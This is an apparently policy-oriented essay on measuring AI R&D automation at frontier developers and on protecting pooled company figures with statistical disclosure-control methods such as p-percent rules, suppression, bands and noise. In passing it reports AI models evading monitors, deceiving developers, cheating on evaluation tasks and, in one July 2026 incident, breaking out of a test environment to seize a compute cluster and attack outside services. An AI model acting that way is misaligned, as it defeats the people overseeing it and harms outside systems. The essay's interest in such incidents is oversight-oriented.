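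The workshop did not mark the distribution of R&D spending, which covers the capital share, as either valuable or easy to collect. It marked the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI systems as valuable, but did not mark them as easy to collect. These results don't show that Chan and colleagues chose badly, because they were looking for neglected measures, including ones that companies might share only in confidence, while the workshop was ranking a wider field. But the results are a reason not to base the whole series on the capital share just because accountants can produce it easily.

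IFP lists five categories of useful information: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities relevant to AI research, companies' own automation activities, their risk management and incidents, and the specifications that describe how their models should behave. Public tests can provide much of the information on capabilities. Model specifications are documents, so averaging them would not be useful to a government. Most of the information suited to a statistical series is about companies' automation activities, and IFP includes two measures of these that would work well on a reporting form. One is the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. The other is how often people review or intervene in each type of task.

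IFP would go further than a pooled series and have companies publish most of these figures themselves. It argues that rivals in the US and China probably already understand the industry-level technical metrics, and that the public interest in individual companies' automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. However, it opposes legal mandates for these disclosures and relies on employees and industry bodies to revive the habit of openness, which seems optimistic. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a collective action problem in which a company may hesitate to develop or share such metrics alone because it fears competitors, regulators and damage to its reputation. They suggest industry commitments or government-facilitated agreements to establish a common baseline.

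### Why definitions must match before figures are added

Companies have disclosed more since the summer of 2026, but in different units. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, meaning that agents do most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the results. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday. The first figure is a share of work and the second is a ratio of time, so they can't be meaningfully added or averaged.

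Growth in the amount of text that AI agents produce is a poor guide to how much research they have taken over. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by this measure, median use of the company's coding agent rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Much of this growth reflects staff switching from chatbots to agents, which produce far more text.

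Figures with the same name can also measure different things. OpenAI counts an agent-workday as eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for 16 hours counts as two workdays whether it solves the problem or makes no progress. The company also counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including some managers and infrastructure staff. Under that definition, a research organization of 1,000 people that uses 3,100 agent-workdays a day would report 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher. If only 600 of those people do research in a stricter sense, a rival with identical operations that counted only such staff would report 5.2.

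The capital share has a similar accounting problem. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips expected to last five years and spends $4 billion on staff. If the government counts money spent during the year, the capital share is 71 percent. If it counts only that year's share of the chips' cost, the computing cost is $2 billion and the capital share is 33 percent. The figure would differ again for companies that rent computing power. The government would have to choose a method before collecting any data.

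Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's disclosures that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding-agent sessions were escalated for human review. For Anthropic, they estimate that people review at most 0.0001 percent of agent activity. The estimates differ at least tenfold, but some of the gap may come from how each company counts. The Anthropic estimate also covers only the company's most-used internal platform and is based on the rate at which its monitors raise flags.

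The word "productivity" causes similar trouble. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain from AI roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research disputed this estimate if Anthropic meant something like how many times faster researchers work. Redwood guessed that a fivefold speed-up of that kind would be enough to double progress. If a survey asked four companies for their "productivity gain", each could easily report a different quantity.

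Epoch AI has published a classification of AI research tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. OpenAI uses the task categories, and Anthropic reports shares by automation level. A government could combine the two by asking every developer for the share of work at each automation level in each task category. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has already recommended making similar reporting mandatory.

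The breakdown by task matters because an overall share can hide the most important change. If a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks, and AI leads 20 of the 100 tasks, the overall share is 20 percent. Those tasks could be spread evenly, two to a line, with people still involved in every line, or they could make up two entire lines, which AI would then lead from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, and a public series could report the number of such lines across the industry.

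### Why most of these figures lag events

Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. The capital share changes once the company has paid for the computing, and an incident enters the count only after someone notices it. Employment figures lag even further, because a company may reduce its researchers' role well before it changes whom it hires. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time such figures show a worrying trend, much of the opportunity to act may have passed.

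Sarma and colleagues nevertheless call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Both views can be right, since internal automation figures trail the change inside the company but may still come before the more capable models that result from it. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, because an AI system has to be able to do a task before a company can assign it that task, but they do not show when the company will do so.

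The change can also be fast. Anthropic's share of AI-led work rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, so a survey taken each January would not have recorded the rise until January 2027. Quarterly collection would be much better, even if the figures were published later.

The most important change in the series might also be one of the smallest. Suppose AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people. Under Amdahl's law, automating 95 percent of the work makes the whole about 17 times as fast, while automating the last 5 percent as well makes it 100 times as fast. Measures of volume are especially weak at this stage. AI already writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merges, so that figure has little room left to rise.

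### A short list

A first public series could include compute efficiency, inference spending compared with salaries, and subversion incidents alongside a catch rate. These would cover the pace of progress, the replacement of human work and the state of oversight. The price-adjusted capital share would help check the spending figure. Governments should also collect data on high-stakes decisions and compute distribution from the start, but they have more reason to delay publication, because both are highly sensitive and companies would need time to agree on definitions.

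The scores below are judgements about each series as developers could report it today. The sensitivity ratings are for a single company's figures and come from Chan and colleagues, except where the table says "probably". Pooling could lower these ratings if it hides each company's figure.

| Candidate series | Meaning | Comparability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Good for the pace of progress; weak on its cause | Fair, if companies use the same tests | Low to moderate |
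| Inference spending compared with salaries | Good, after adjusting for prices | Fair; needs one way to value computing | Probably moderate |
| Capital share | Fair; large training runs also raise it | Good, once accounting rules match | Moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Good with a catch rate; poor without one | Poor until companies share a definition | Moderate to high |
| Catch rate for planted flaws | Good for oversight | Fair, if everyone plants similar flaws | Low to moderate |
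| Share of AI-led work, by task | Good, especially with fully AI-led lines flagged | Fair, using Epoch AI's scheme | Probably moderate to high |
| Internal inference as a share of computing power | Good alongside external deployment | Poor; companies classify work differently | High |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Good, but subjective | Poor | High |
| Share of code written by AI | Poor; already near its ceiling | Fair | Probably low |

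## Pooling companies' figures without exposing any one of them

A pooled total protects a company only if the other contributors can't use it to work out that company's figure. They rarely can when thousands of shops contribute, but perhaps four to seven developers would report on AI R&D automation, and each would already know its own figure. Statistical agencies have long dealt with industries that have this few companies, such as mining. Their methods would let a government publish some of the series on the short list, mainly as averages, ratios and bands. For other series, the same methods would make the figures so imprecise that they were nearly useless.

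### The subtraction attack

Suppose two developers report what they spent on running AI agents for research, and a government publishes the total, $9 billion. The developer that spent $4 billion can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival spent $5 billion. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), illustrates this subtraction attack with the only two mining companies in a region. Statistical agencies usually assume that the attacker is a competitor who knows the industry well and already knows part of the total.

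When a total covers three companies, none can work out another's exact figure alone, because subtracting its own figure leaves the sum of the other two. Companies could still combine their figures to work out a competitor's. The handbook treats three companies doing this to a fourth as mostly theoretical, but points out that a financial adviser who works for all three could make the same calculation. A cloud company that rents chips to several AI developers could be in that position for any series on computing power.

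Publishing an average instead of a total doesn't help, since anyone who knows how many companies reported can multiply to recover the total. A total can expose a company even to someone who contributed no figures of their own. If one mining company has 99 percent of a region's turnover and 50 tiny ones share the rest, the regional total is a very good estimate of the large company's turnover.

### Rules for deciding whether a total is safe

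Agencies test each total before they publish it. Call the companies' values $x_1 \geq x_2 \geq \dots \geq x_N$ and their total $X$.

The minimum-count rule lets an agency publish a figure only if enough companies contributed to it, usually at least three. The US Geological Survey, which collects data from American mining companies, follows this rule. Its *Talc and Pyrophyllite* (2026) puts the 2025 output of three talc producers at 490,000 tons but withholds the output of the two companies that mine pyrophyllite, a similar mineral.

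The dominance rule, or $(n,k)$ rule, deals with large companies. It forbids publication if the $n$ largest companies account for more than $k$ percent of the total:

$$x_1+\dots+x_n>\frac{k}{100}X.$$

USGS's *Proprietary Data* limits one company's share of a total to 75 percent and two companies' combined share to 90 percent. Some agencies have checked only the largest company's share, which is a mistake. If a total is 100,000 and the two largest companies have 50,000 and 49,000, it passes a 90 percent limit for one company. But the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest company's at 51,000, only 2 percent too high.

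The p-percent rule tests for exactly this attack. It allows publication only if

$$X-x_1-x_2\geq\frac{p}{100}x_1.$$

The second-largest company can most closely estimate the largest company's figure, because it has the largest figure of its own to subtract from the total. Its estimate, $X-x_2$, is too high by the combined value of all the smaller companies. The rule requires this error to be at least $p$ percent of the largest company's true value. Hundepool and colleagues prefer this rule to a dominance rule for two companies, which withholds some figures unnecessarily because it measures the error against the total.

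Here are two invented industries of five developers, tested at $p=15$:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' values | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 65, 28, 3, 2, 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Total minus the two largest | 30 | 7 |
| 15 percent of the largest | 6 | 9.75 |
| Second company's estimate of the largest | 70 (75 percent too high) | 72 (about 11 percent too high) |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

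Both totals are 100 and both come from five companies, so a minimum-count rule would treat them alike. Adding companies to Industry B might not help. If two more developers joined with a value of 1 each, the smaller companies would have 9 between them, still less than 9.75. The combined size of the third-largest company and those below it matters more than the number of companies.

Officials have to combine companies with the same owner before they apply any of these rules. Otherwise three apparent contributors could be a parent company and two subsidiaries.

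Keeping $p$ secret adds some protection. Suppose the second company in Industry A knows that officials use $p=15$. Because officials published the total, the company can infer that $1.15x_1\leq70$, so the leader's value is at most about 61 instead of 70. The handbook therefore calls it essential to keep the parameters confidential, although USGS prints its own limits in a public leaflet. For AI statistics, a secret $p$ would also make it harder for outsiders to check that officials had withheld an embarrassing figure for a proper reason. A government could let an independent auditor see $p$.

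Companies can also agree to take the risk. *Survey Methods for Nonfuel Minerals* (Busse, 2016) explains that USGS may publish a figure it would otherwise withhold if the company consents in writing and the other respondents stay protected. If the leader in Industry B consented, officials would only need to protect the others, the largest of which has 28. The leader's best estimate of that figure would be $100-65=35$, which is 25 percent too high, so the total would pass. This works only if the leader keeps its own figure private. If the leader announced it, the company with 3 could calculate $100-65-3=32$, which is only 14 percent too high.

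### When rivals can estimate the smaller companies

Industry A passes the p-percent rule by a wide margin, but that margin depends on what the second-largest company knows about the three smallest. If those three have published their figures, the second-largest company can calculate $100-30-15-10-5=40$, which is the largest company's exact figure.

It can come close without exact figures. If it can estimate the three smallest companies' combined value, which is really 30, to within 10 percent, it knows that they have between 27 and 33. The leader must then have between 37 and 43, so its estimate of the leader's figure is at most 7.5 percent out, half the minimum error that officials wanted to guarantee.

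A stricter version, the $(p,q)$ rule, allows for this knowledge. If rivals can estimate the smaller companies' combined value $X_R$ to within $q$ percent, officials should withhold the total when

$$\frac{q}{100}X_R<\frac{p}{100}x_1.$$

In Industry A, this means withholding the total if $q$ is less than 20. The ordinary p-percent rule is the special case $q=100$, which assumes that rivals know almost nothing about the smaller companies. That may be reasonable for bakeries or small mines, but it is a poor assumption for frontier developers, because journalists and investors constantly try to estimate their spending and computing power.

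Voluntary disclosures make the problem worse, because anyone could subtract Anthropic's 26 percent for AI-led work from a pooled figure that used the same definition. A sensible minimum-count rule for AI would require at least three companies whose figures are neither public nor easy to estimate. In large industries, officials usually can't find out which figures outsiders already know. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total from 100 companies, 99 of which publish their accounts, so that anyone could work out the last company's figure. With five developers, officials can check what each has published before every release.

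### How the Geological Survey hides one lithium mine

An agency may have to withhold a national total to protect a single company, as with US lithium production. *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), a chapter in the USGS's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), reports that commercial-scale US production came from one brine operation in Nevada. The chapter's table has a "W", for withheld, in place of the US production figure for every year from 2021 to 2025.

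Hiding that row alone would have achieved nothing. Apart from changes in stocks, USGS calculates consumption as

$$\text{consumption}=\text{production}+\text{imports}-\text{exports}.$$

The table lists imports of 3,800 tons and exports of 2,000 tons for 2025, so anyone who knew consumption could calculate production. USGS therefore withholds consumption as well. This practice, called secondary suppression, means withholding a harmless figure because readers could use it to recover a sensitive one. For the same reason, the world total of 290,000 tons excludes the United States.

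USGS still wants to show how much the country depends on imports, so it gives a range, reporting that net imports in 2025 were "more than 50 percent" of consumption. Readers can use even this range to work out an upper limit on domestic production. Net imports were 1,800 tons, so consumption must have been less than 3,600 tons and domestic production less than 1,800 tons, ignoring changes in stocks.

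Outside estimates narrow the USGS range further. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) reports that the mine, Albemarle's Silver Peak, has produced 5,000 to 6,000 tons of lithium a year. That figure probably refers to lithium carbonate, since it would contradict the USGS range if it referred to pure lithium. Lithium carbonate is about 19 percent lithium by weight, so the mine's lithium output would be roughly 940 to 1,130 tons a year. A careful reader can get fairly close to the number that USGS has removed from its tables.

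In a summary of the same data, USGS (2026) adds that US lithium production rose in 2025, without giving an amount. Publishing only the direction of change is a useful compromise when several companies contribute, but here it reveals that Albemarle's mine, the only producer, increased its output.

Leaving the United States out of the world total barely changes it, since the Nevada mine probably accounts for less than half a percent. Withholding a company's figures does more damage when that company makes up a large share of the total, as a leading AI developer would. It also limits what other people can do with the data. *US Import Dependency and China's Share*, a chart from the Washington think tank Third Way, marks cesium, antimony, tungsten, magnesium compounds, barite and silicon as having data that USGS withheld. For tungsten, USGS's *Tungsten* (2026) gives no figure for US consumption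 or industry stocks in any of the last five years, so readers can't tell from the table whether the country is using more of it.

USGS has a strong reason to be this careful because reporting is voluntary, according to its *Minerals Data Collection*. A government could compel AI developers to report, but according to *Magnitude tabular data*, a company that fears exposure may give inaccurate information even if the survey is compulsory. With only five companies reporting, one careless or evasive answer could make the total unreliable.

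### What suppression costs in a detailed table

The need for secondary suppression grows with each extra breakdown. In the handbook's example, a sector's production is €56,600 million, and two of its three subsectors produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million. If officials withhold only the third subsector's figure, readers can subtract the other two from the total and find that it is €998 million. To prevent this, officials have to also withhold the figure for one of the other two subsectors or the sector total.

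A table of developers' computing power would have the same problem. It might have rows for training, experiments, internal inference and service to customers, followed by a total. If the internal inference figure failed the p-percent test, officials would have to withhold at least one other row to protect it, even though that row would be safe to publish on its own.

*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 percent of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in the US government's quarterly census of jobs and wages are missing because of suppression. The census covers more than 10 million workplaces, but it publishes figures by county and detailed industry, so many cells have few employers. With five developers, every cell would have few contributors, so a government should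 start with industry-wide figures and add breakdowns only if they pass disclosure checks.

The census also shows the danger of having more than one publisher. States own their data and can release statistics separately from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. Webb and colleagues explain that someone could combine a federal table with one state's release to undo the protection of another state's data. California, New York and a federal office could create the same problem by publishing separate counts of AI incidents. Suppose one office counted nine incidents at five developers, and another counted seven at four of those developers, for the same year and using the same definition. Anyone could subtract to find that the fifth developer had two. The offices would need to agree beforehand which companies and periods their figures cover.

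### Rounding, bands and index numbers

Rounding keeps a figure in the table but makes it harder to estimate one company's share precisely by subtraction. Simmons (2026), in *Vermiculite*, rounds the combined output of two American producers to the nearest 100,000 tons. The published figure is 100,000 tons for every year from 2021 to 2025. That could mean anything from 50,000 to 150,000 tons, so output could have fallen by almost two-thirds without changing it.

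Figures for potash, a fertilizer ingredient with four American producers, need less rounding. *Potash* (Jasinski, 2026) rounds output to two significant digits, giving 480,000 tons in 2021, 390,000 in 2023 and 500,000 in 2025, so the fall and recovery are still easy to see. But this rounding shifts the total by only about 1 percent, so it protects a small producer much better than a large one. An agency can also apply extra rounding only where it is needed, as USGS's *Perlite* (2026) does in a footnote for 2023 alone.

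Reporting a total as a wide band works like coarse rounding. If a government reported Industry A's total as "75 to 125", the company with 30 would know only that the other four had between 45 and 95 combined. But the band would hide a rise from 76 to 124 and make a rise from 124 to 126 look like a large increase. Officials should set the boundaries before they see the data, because boundaries chosen to fit the actual total would reveal it.

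A band is much safer than the range from the smallest value to the largest. In Industry A that range is 5 to 40, so publishing it would reveal two companies' exact figures. Agencies typically prohibit releasing a group's minimum or maximum for this reason, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022). The median has a similar weakness when there are five companies, since it is the middle company's exact figure.

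Statisticians have a method for publishing the narrowest safe interval for each hidden figure instead of removing it. According to the handbook, agencies had not adopted it, partly because most users seem to prefer actual numbers and because it tends to affect more cells. The number of affected cells matters less in a short table about AI. Intervals should also be easier to introduce here than in established economic statistics, because readers of a new series would not be used to exact figures.

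An index shows how a total changes without revealing the total itself. Officials set the first period's total to 100 and express later totals relative to it. If spending on research agents rises from $20 billion to $26 billion, the index rises from 100 to 130. A developer that spent $6 billion can't subtract its spending from 130, because it doesn't know how many dollars an index point represents. According to the handbook, ratios and indexes usually avoid the subtraction problem for this reason.

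The protection lasts only while the base amount stays secret. If an official mentioned the $20 billion at a hearing, readers could turn every index value, past and future, back into dollars. An index also hides the level, which is often what the public most needs to know. An index of 130 could mean that AI's share of the work had risen from 2 to 2.6 percent or from 50 to 65 percent.

### Why noise can swamp a total from five companies

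Officials could also add a random amount to each published total, so that a rival that subtracts its own figure gets an answer that is wrong by an unknown amount. Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the published result can depend on whether any one respondent is in the data.

In one common version, officials first set a cap $\Delta$ on how much a single company can contribute. They then add noise from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of

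$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\mu},$$

where a smaller $\mu$ means stronger protection. At $\mu=1$, a reader who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has only about a 26 percent chance of correctly detecting that a particular company is in the data.

Suppose officials want this protection for Industry A and set the cap at 50, above the leader's 40. The noise then has a standard deviation of 50, while the true total is 100. About one release in three would be off by more than 50, and about one in 44 would be negative. The same noise would be trivial for 5,000 companies averaging 20 each, because their total would be 100,000 and the typical error about 0.05 percent. The noise depends on the largest possible contribution, not on the number of companies, so a small industry gets the same absolute error on a much smaller total.

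Lowering the cap to 20 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 20, but it introduces bias because officials have to count the companies with 40 and 30 as 20 each. The total before noise falls from 100 to 70, and future growth at the two leading companies wouldn't appear. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, describe this choice between noise and bias for data in which a few employers have most of the jobs. They add that traditional suppression and older noise methods offer no formal guarantee and can reveal information about the largest contributors.

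One solution is to weaken privacy protection as the figure a company reports grows, according to a published formula. This preserves large companies' effect on the total and may work for an official table of jobs by county, but it is badly suited to AI because rivals most want to learn the leading developer's figures.

Webb and colleagues offer a more promising approach. They point out that ordinary differential privacy hides whether a company is in the data, which is rarely a secret for large businesses. They instead try to stop readers from estimating a company's figures too precisely. Small companies get more protection in proportion to their size, while large ones get more in absolute terms.

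In a simple version for Industry A, officials might decide to make it hard for readers to tell whether the leader's value is 40 or 48. At $\mu=1$, this requires noise with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 50. A total of 100 would usually be published as a figure between 84 and 116, which is accurate enough to show a doubling but not a 10 percent rise.

Repeated releases make this harder, because readers can average out independent noise. Protection levels combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. To keep the combined level at 1 over four quarterly releases, each release must have $\mu=0.5$, which doubles the noise's standard deviation to 16. Over five years of quarterly releases, the standard deviation would be about 36, too large for the series to show most of the changes it was meant to track. Rounding and bands give weaker guarantees, but for so few companies they are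 probably more useful.

### Entries, exits and mergers

A total that passes every test by itself can still expose a company when readers compare it with the previous total. Suppose five developers have a total of 100, which has been growing by about 3 each quarter. A sixth starts reporting, and the next total is 118. Because its entry is public, readers can estimate its figure at about 15. They can estimate the figure of a company that stops reporting in the same way.

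American lithium production had an exit of this kind. Jaskula (2025) reports in *Lithium* that low prices led a magnesium producer in Utah to idle its lithium output in 2024, leaving only the Nevada operation. USGS withheld the yearly totals. If it had published them, readers could have roughly estimated Utah's output from the drop, and later totals would have been Nevada's alone.

Mergers can also expose old data. Suppose the companies in Industry A with 30 and 15 merge. The new company has both sets of records, so it can subtract 45 instead of 30 from a total published before the merger. This lowers its estimate of the leader's old value from 70 to 55, closer to the true value of 40. Staff who move between companies could make a similar calculation if they remember the figures. Officials can't withdraw a total once it is published, so they should leave a margin above the minimum when they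 first apply the p-percent rule.

When a company enters or leaves the pool, the best solution is to publish growth only for companies that reported in both periods. If five developers' total rises from 100 to 103 in the quarter a sixth joins, officials report growth of 3 percent and leave out the sixth until the following quarter. They can then link the growth rates into an index. The series would miss the jump in activity when a company enters, which could matter if the newcomer is large. It would also fail the minimum-count rule sooner after an exit, because only companies that reported in both periods count.

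Withholding a figure can itself give readers a clue. A table in an old edition of USGS's *Vermiculite* chapter gives American output as 171,000 tons for 1995, then withholds it for each year from 1996 to 1999 without explaining the change. If a total disappeared from an AI series for one quarter, readers would be tempted to conclude that one developer had pulled far ahead. Officials could reduce such clues by deciding once a year which figures to withhold and keeping to that decision all year, although they would sometimes withhold a figure that had become safe to publish.

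### Identifying a developer from an incident

*Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of a US government working paper, distinguishes tables of counts from tables of magnitudes. An incident total looks like a count, but for disclosure control it behaves like a magnitude, because one company can contribute many incidents. Suppose five developers report 9, 2, 1, 0 and 0 incidents. The total of 12 fails the p-percent rule at 15 percent, because the three smallest companies have only 1 incident between them, which is less than 15 percent of the largest company's 9 (1.35). Officials should therefore check how many companies contributed to a figure, as well as how many incidents it includes.

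*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) distinguishes two risks, either of which can occur without the other: identity disclosure, in which a reader links an anonymous record to a respondent, and attribute disclosure, in which a reader learns something about a respondent.

OpenAI's shutdown of a training service in July 2026 shows how identity disclosure could happen. Suppose a government published an anonymous entry that read, "third quarter, internal model, research infrastructure compromised, training service suspended". Anyone who had read OpenAI's account would recognize the company. If the entry also gave the number of days before staff noticed and whether the model had evaded a monitor, readers could learn those facts about OpenAI, even if it had kept them private.

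Attribute disclosure can happen without anyone linking an entry to a company. If the government reported that all five developers had caught a model deceiving them, readers would know this about each one. A report of no incidents would similarly reveal that each company's figure was zero.

Officials can reduce the risk of exposing a company by publishing separate yearly tables for incident type, method of discovery and severity. Readers could then see that three incidents involved stolen weights and that monitors caught seven incidents, but not whether monitors caught the thefts. Leaving out the month and the model's purpose would also help. These steps make the data considerably less useful to engineers, who often need the combination of details to prevent a repeat. Officials should publish a full description only when the company consents or has already disclosed the same facts. Otherwise,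 in a small industry, they can safely publish no more than a broad category and a band such as "5 to 14 incidents".

### Series that could survive with four to seven reporters

Simple averages of percentages are the safest figures to pool, because each company counts equally and none can dominate the result. Suppose five developers report yearly reductions of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 percent in the computing power they need for a fixed result. The published average is 50. The company that reported 55 can work out that the other four average 48.75, but not how they differ from one another. Rounding the published average to the nearest 5 points would make even that estimate less exact. The average also hides how far ahead the leading company is, but here that helps protect the company's figure.

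An average hides individual companies' figures less well when it is close to the maximum possible value. If AI writes an average of 96 percent of the code at five developers, their figures add up to 480. Any four of them can add up to at most 400, so every company's figure must be between 80 and 100 percent.

For spending, officials could divide the companies' total inference costs by their total research salaries and publish only the ratio. A rival could not subtract its own figures without knowing both totals. But if analysts can estimate total salaries closely, they can multiply by the ratio to recover total inference spending. Officials should therefore test total inference spending with the p-percent rule before publishing the ratio, and run the same check for the capital share.

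The suggestions below are judgements. They assume that companies report under the same definition and that at least three of the figures are neither public nor easy to estimate.

| Series | Form that could survive | Main weakness with few reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Simple average, to the nearest 5 points | Companies may publish their own figures |
| Catch rate for planted flaws | Simple average, to the nearest 5 points | A very high average reveals that every company is near the ceiling |
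| Inference spending compared with salaries | Ratio of industry totals, rounded | Analysts may be able to estimate salaries |
| Capital share | Ratio of industry totals, to the nearest 5 points | One very large developer may dominate |
| Share of AI-led work | Simple average, without a breakdown by task at first | Anthropic has already published a figure |
| Subversion incidents | Yearly total in wide bands | One company may account for most incidents |
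| Internal inference as a share of computing power | Simple average in 10-point bands | Adding amounts by purpose would require heavy suppression |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Direction of change only | Each company makes few such decisions |

The number of reporting companies matters most when companies publish their own figures. With four companies, an average becomes unsafe once two disclose their figures, because each of the remaining two can work out the other's. With seven, four could disclose theirs and the other three would still be hidden. A government that starts with four should therefore expect to withhold some series from time to time, especially those that companies like to advertise. Antitrust enforcers may also require more contributors than disclosure control does.

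Breakdowns by task will be the hardest to publish. Seven developers might report on AI-written code while only two let AI choose research questions. The figure on choosing research questions would be among the most important in the series, but officials would have to withhold it under the minimum-count rule. They could merge it with a related task, such as experiment design, until a third company reported. The merged figure would at least show that AI had begun to take over work that research scientists used to do.

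## Deciding how long to wait before publishing

A pooled figure can pass every disclosure check and still reveal too much if it is published too soon. Suppose that between January and March one of five developers starts a very large training run, which raises training's share of its computing power from 20 to 80 percent. If the other four change nothing, the industry average rises by 12 points. If the government publishes this average in April, every rival learns that one of the developers has started a large project, and a well-informed rival can probably guess which one. By October the run has finished and the model may be on sale, so publishing the same average then reveals much less.

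A release lag also protects a company that has found a weakness but not yet fixed it. IFP recounts that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If a public table had shown several escapes by the same route before engineers closed that route, attackers would have known where to look.

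Developers already guard this kind of information closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". But METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Pooled statistics fall somewhere between the two in sensitivity, so some of them probably need only a short wait.

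How long a figure stays sensitive depends on its subject. A training run may stay secret for a few months, and a software flaw until someone patches it. An order for chips due in two years, however, could reveal a company's plans for most of that time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for openness in general but make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies could not match.

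### How quickly a figure goes out of date

If a measure of capability doubles every $d$ months, a figure that is $L$ months old understates the present level by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes half the time. IFP's 2026 paper cites a doubling time of roughly seven months. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was again about seven months (196 days) since 2019, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

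| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17 | About 300 |

The 89-day estimate is the least certain, because it covers only about two years of models and METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. But a year's delay would make a capability figure much less useful on any of these trends, and a two-year delay would leave it useful mainly as a historical record.

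The formula can also help officials choose a lag. If they want a published figure to understate the present by no more than a factor $F$, the longest acceptable lag is

$$L_{\max}=d\log_2 F.$$

For a factor of two, the wait is one doubling time, which is seven months on the long trend, a little over four on the trend since 2023 and about three on the trend since 2024. Producing the figure takes up some of that time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model, and often longer when its software breaks or a model cheats on the tasks.

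The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, though one type of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is a problem for measuring the most capable models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

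A lag factor of three does not always mean the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Figures on how companies use AI may go out of date at a different rate from benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

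But some internal measures change faster. For example, Anthropic's share of AI-led work doubled more than four times in the six months to August. At 26 percent, it can double less than twice more before reaching 100 percent, so the formula is no use for projecting it. For such percentages, officials could instead publish the largest change so far over a period as long as the lag. A reader who sees "26 percent, six months ago" next to "largest six-month change so far: 25 points" will understand that the current share may be much higher.

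### The age of incidents in a yearly report

A yearly incident report mixes recent incidents with old ones. Suppose it covers January to December and comes out $P$ months after the year ends. If officials review each incident immediately, the newest is about $P$ months old at publication and the oldest about $12+P$. A report due on January 1, like California's, therefore contains incidents from nearly zero to twelve months old. If an office needs three months to check and edit its report, the incidents would be 3 to 15 months old at publication, or 9 months on average if they occur evenly through the year.

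On the 131-day doubling trend, models' time horizons grow more than fourfold in nine months, so the average incident would involve much weaker models than the ones in use when people read about it.

Under a rule like California's, which counts incidents by date of review, a slow review can keep an incident out of the published statistics for an extra year. Complicated incidents probably take longest to review, so they are the most likely to miss the cut-off. Officials could avoid this delay by counting incidents by date of discovery and marking recent ones as provisional.

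Quarterly reports with the same three months of preparation would contain incidents only 3 to 6 months old, but with so few developers, a quarterly count might be too small to publish safely. A twelve-month total that officials update every quarter would be a reasonable compromise. However, subtracting one total from the next gives the newest quarter's count minus the count for the same quarter a year earlier, so anyone who knows the older count can work out the new one. Publishing the totals in wide bands would hide most of these differences.

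### How long other disclosures wait

Legislators and regulators elsewhere have chosen waits from six weeks to more than five years. They allow the longer waits mostly for disclosures that name people or companies.

| Disclosure | Wait | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Large US investment managers' shareholdings | Up to 45 days after the quarter ends | Each manager's holdings, by name |
| US companies' counts of foreign-intelligence orders | Often at least 180 days, or a year for the narrowest bands | Bands such as 0–499 |
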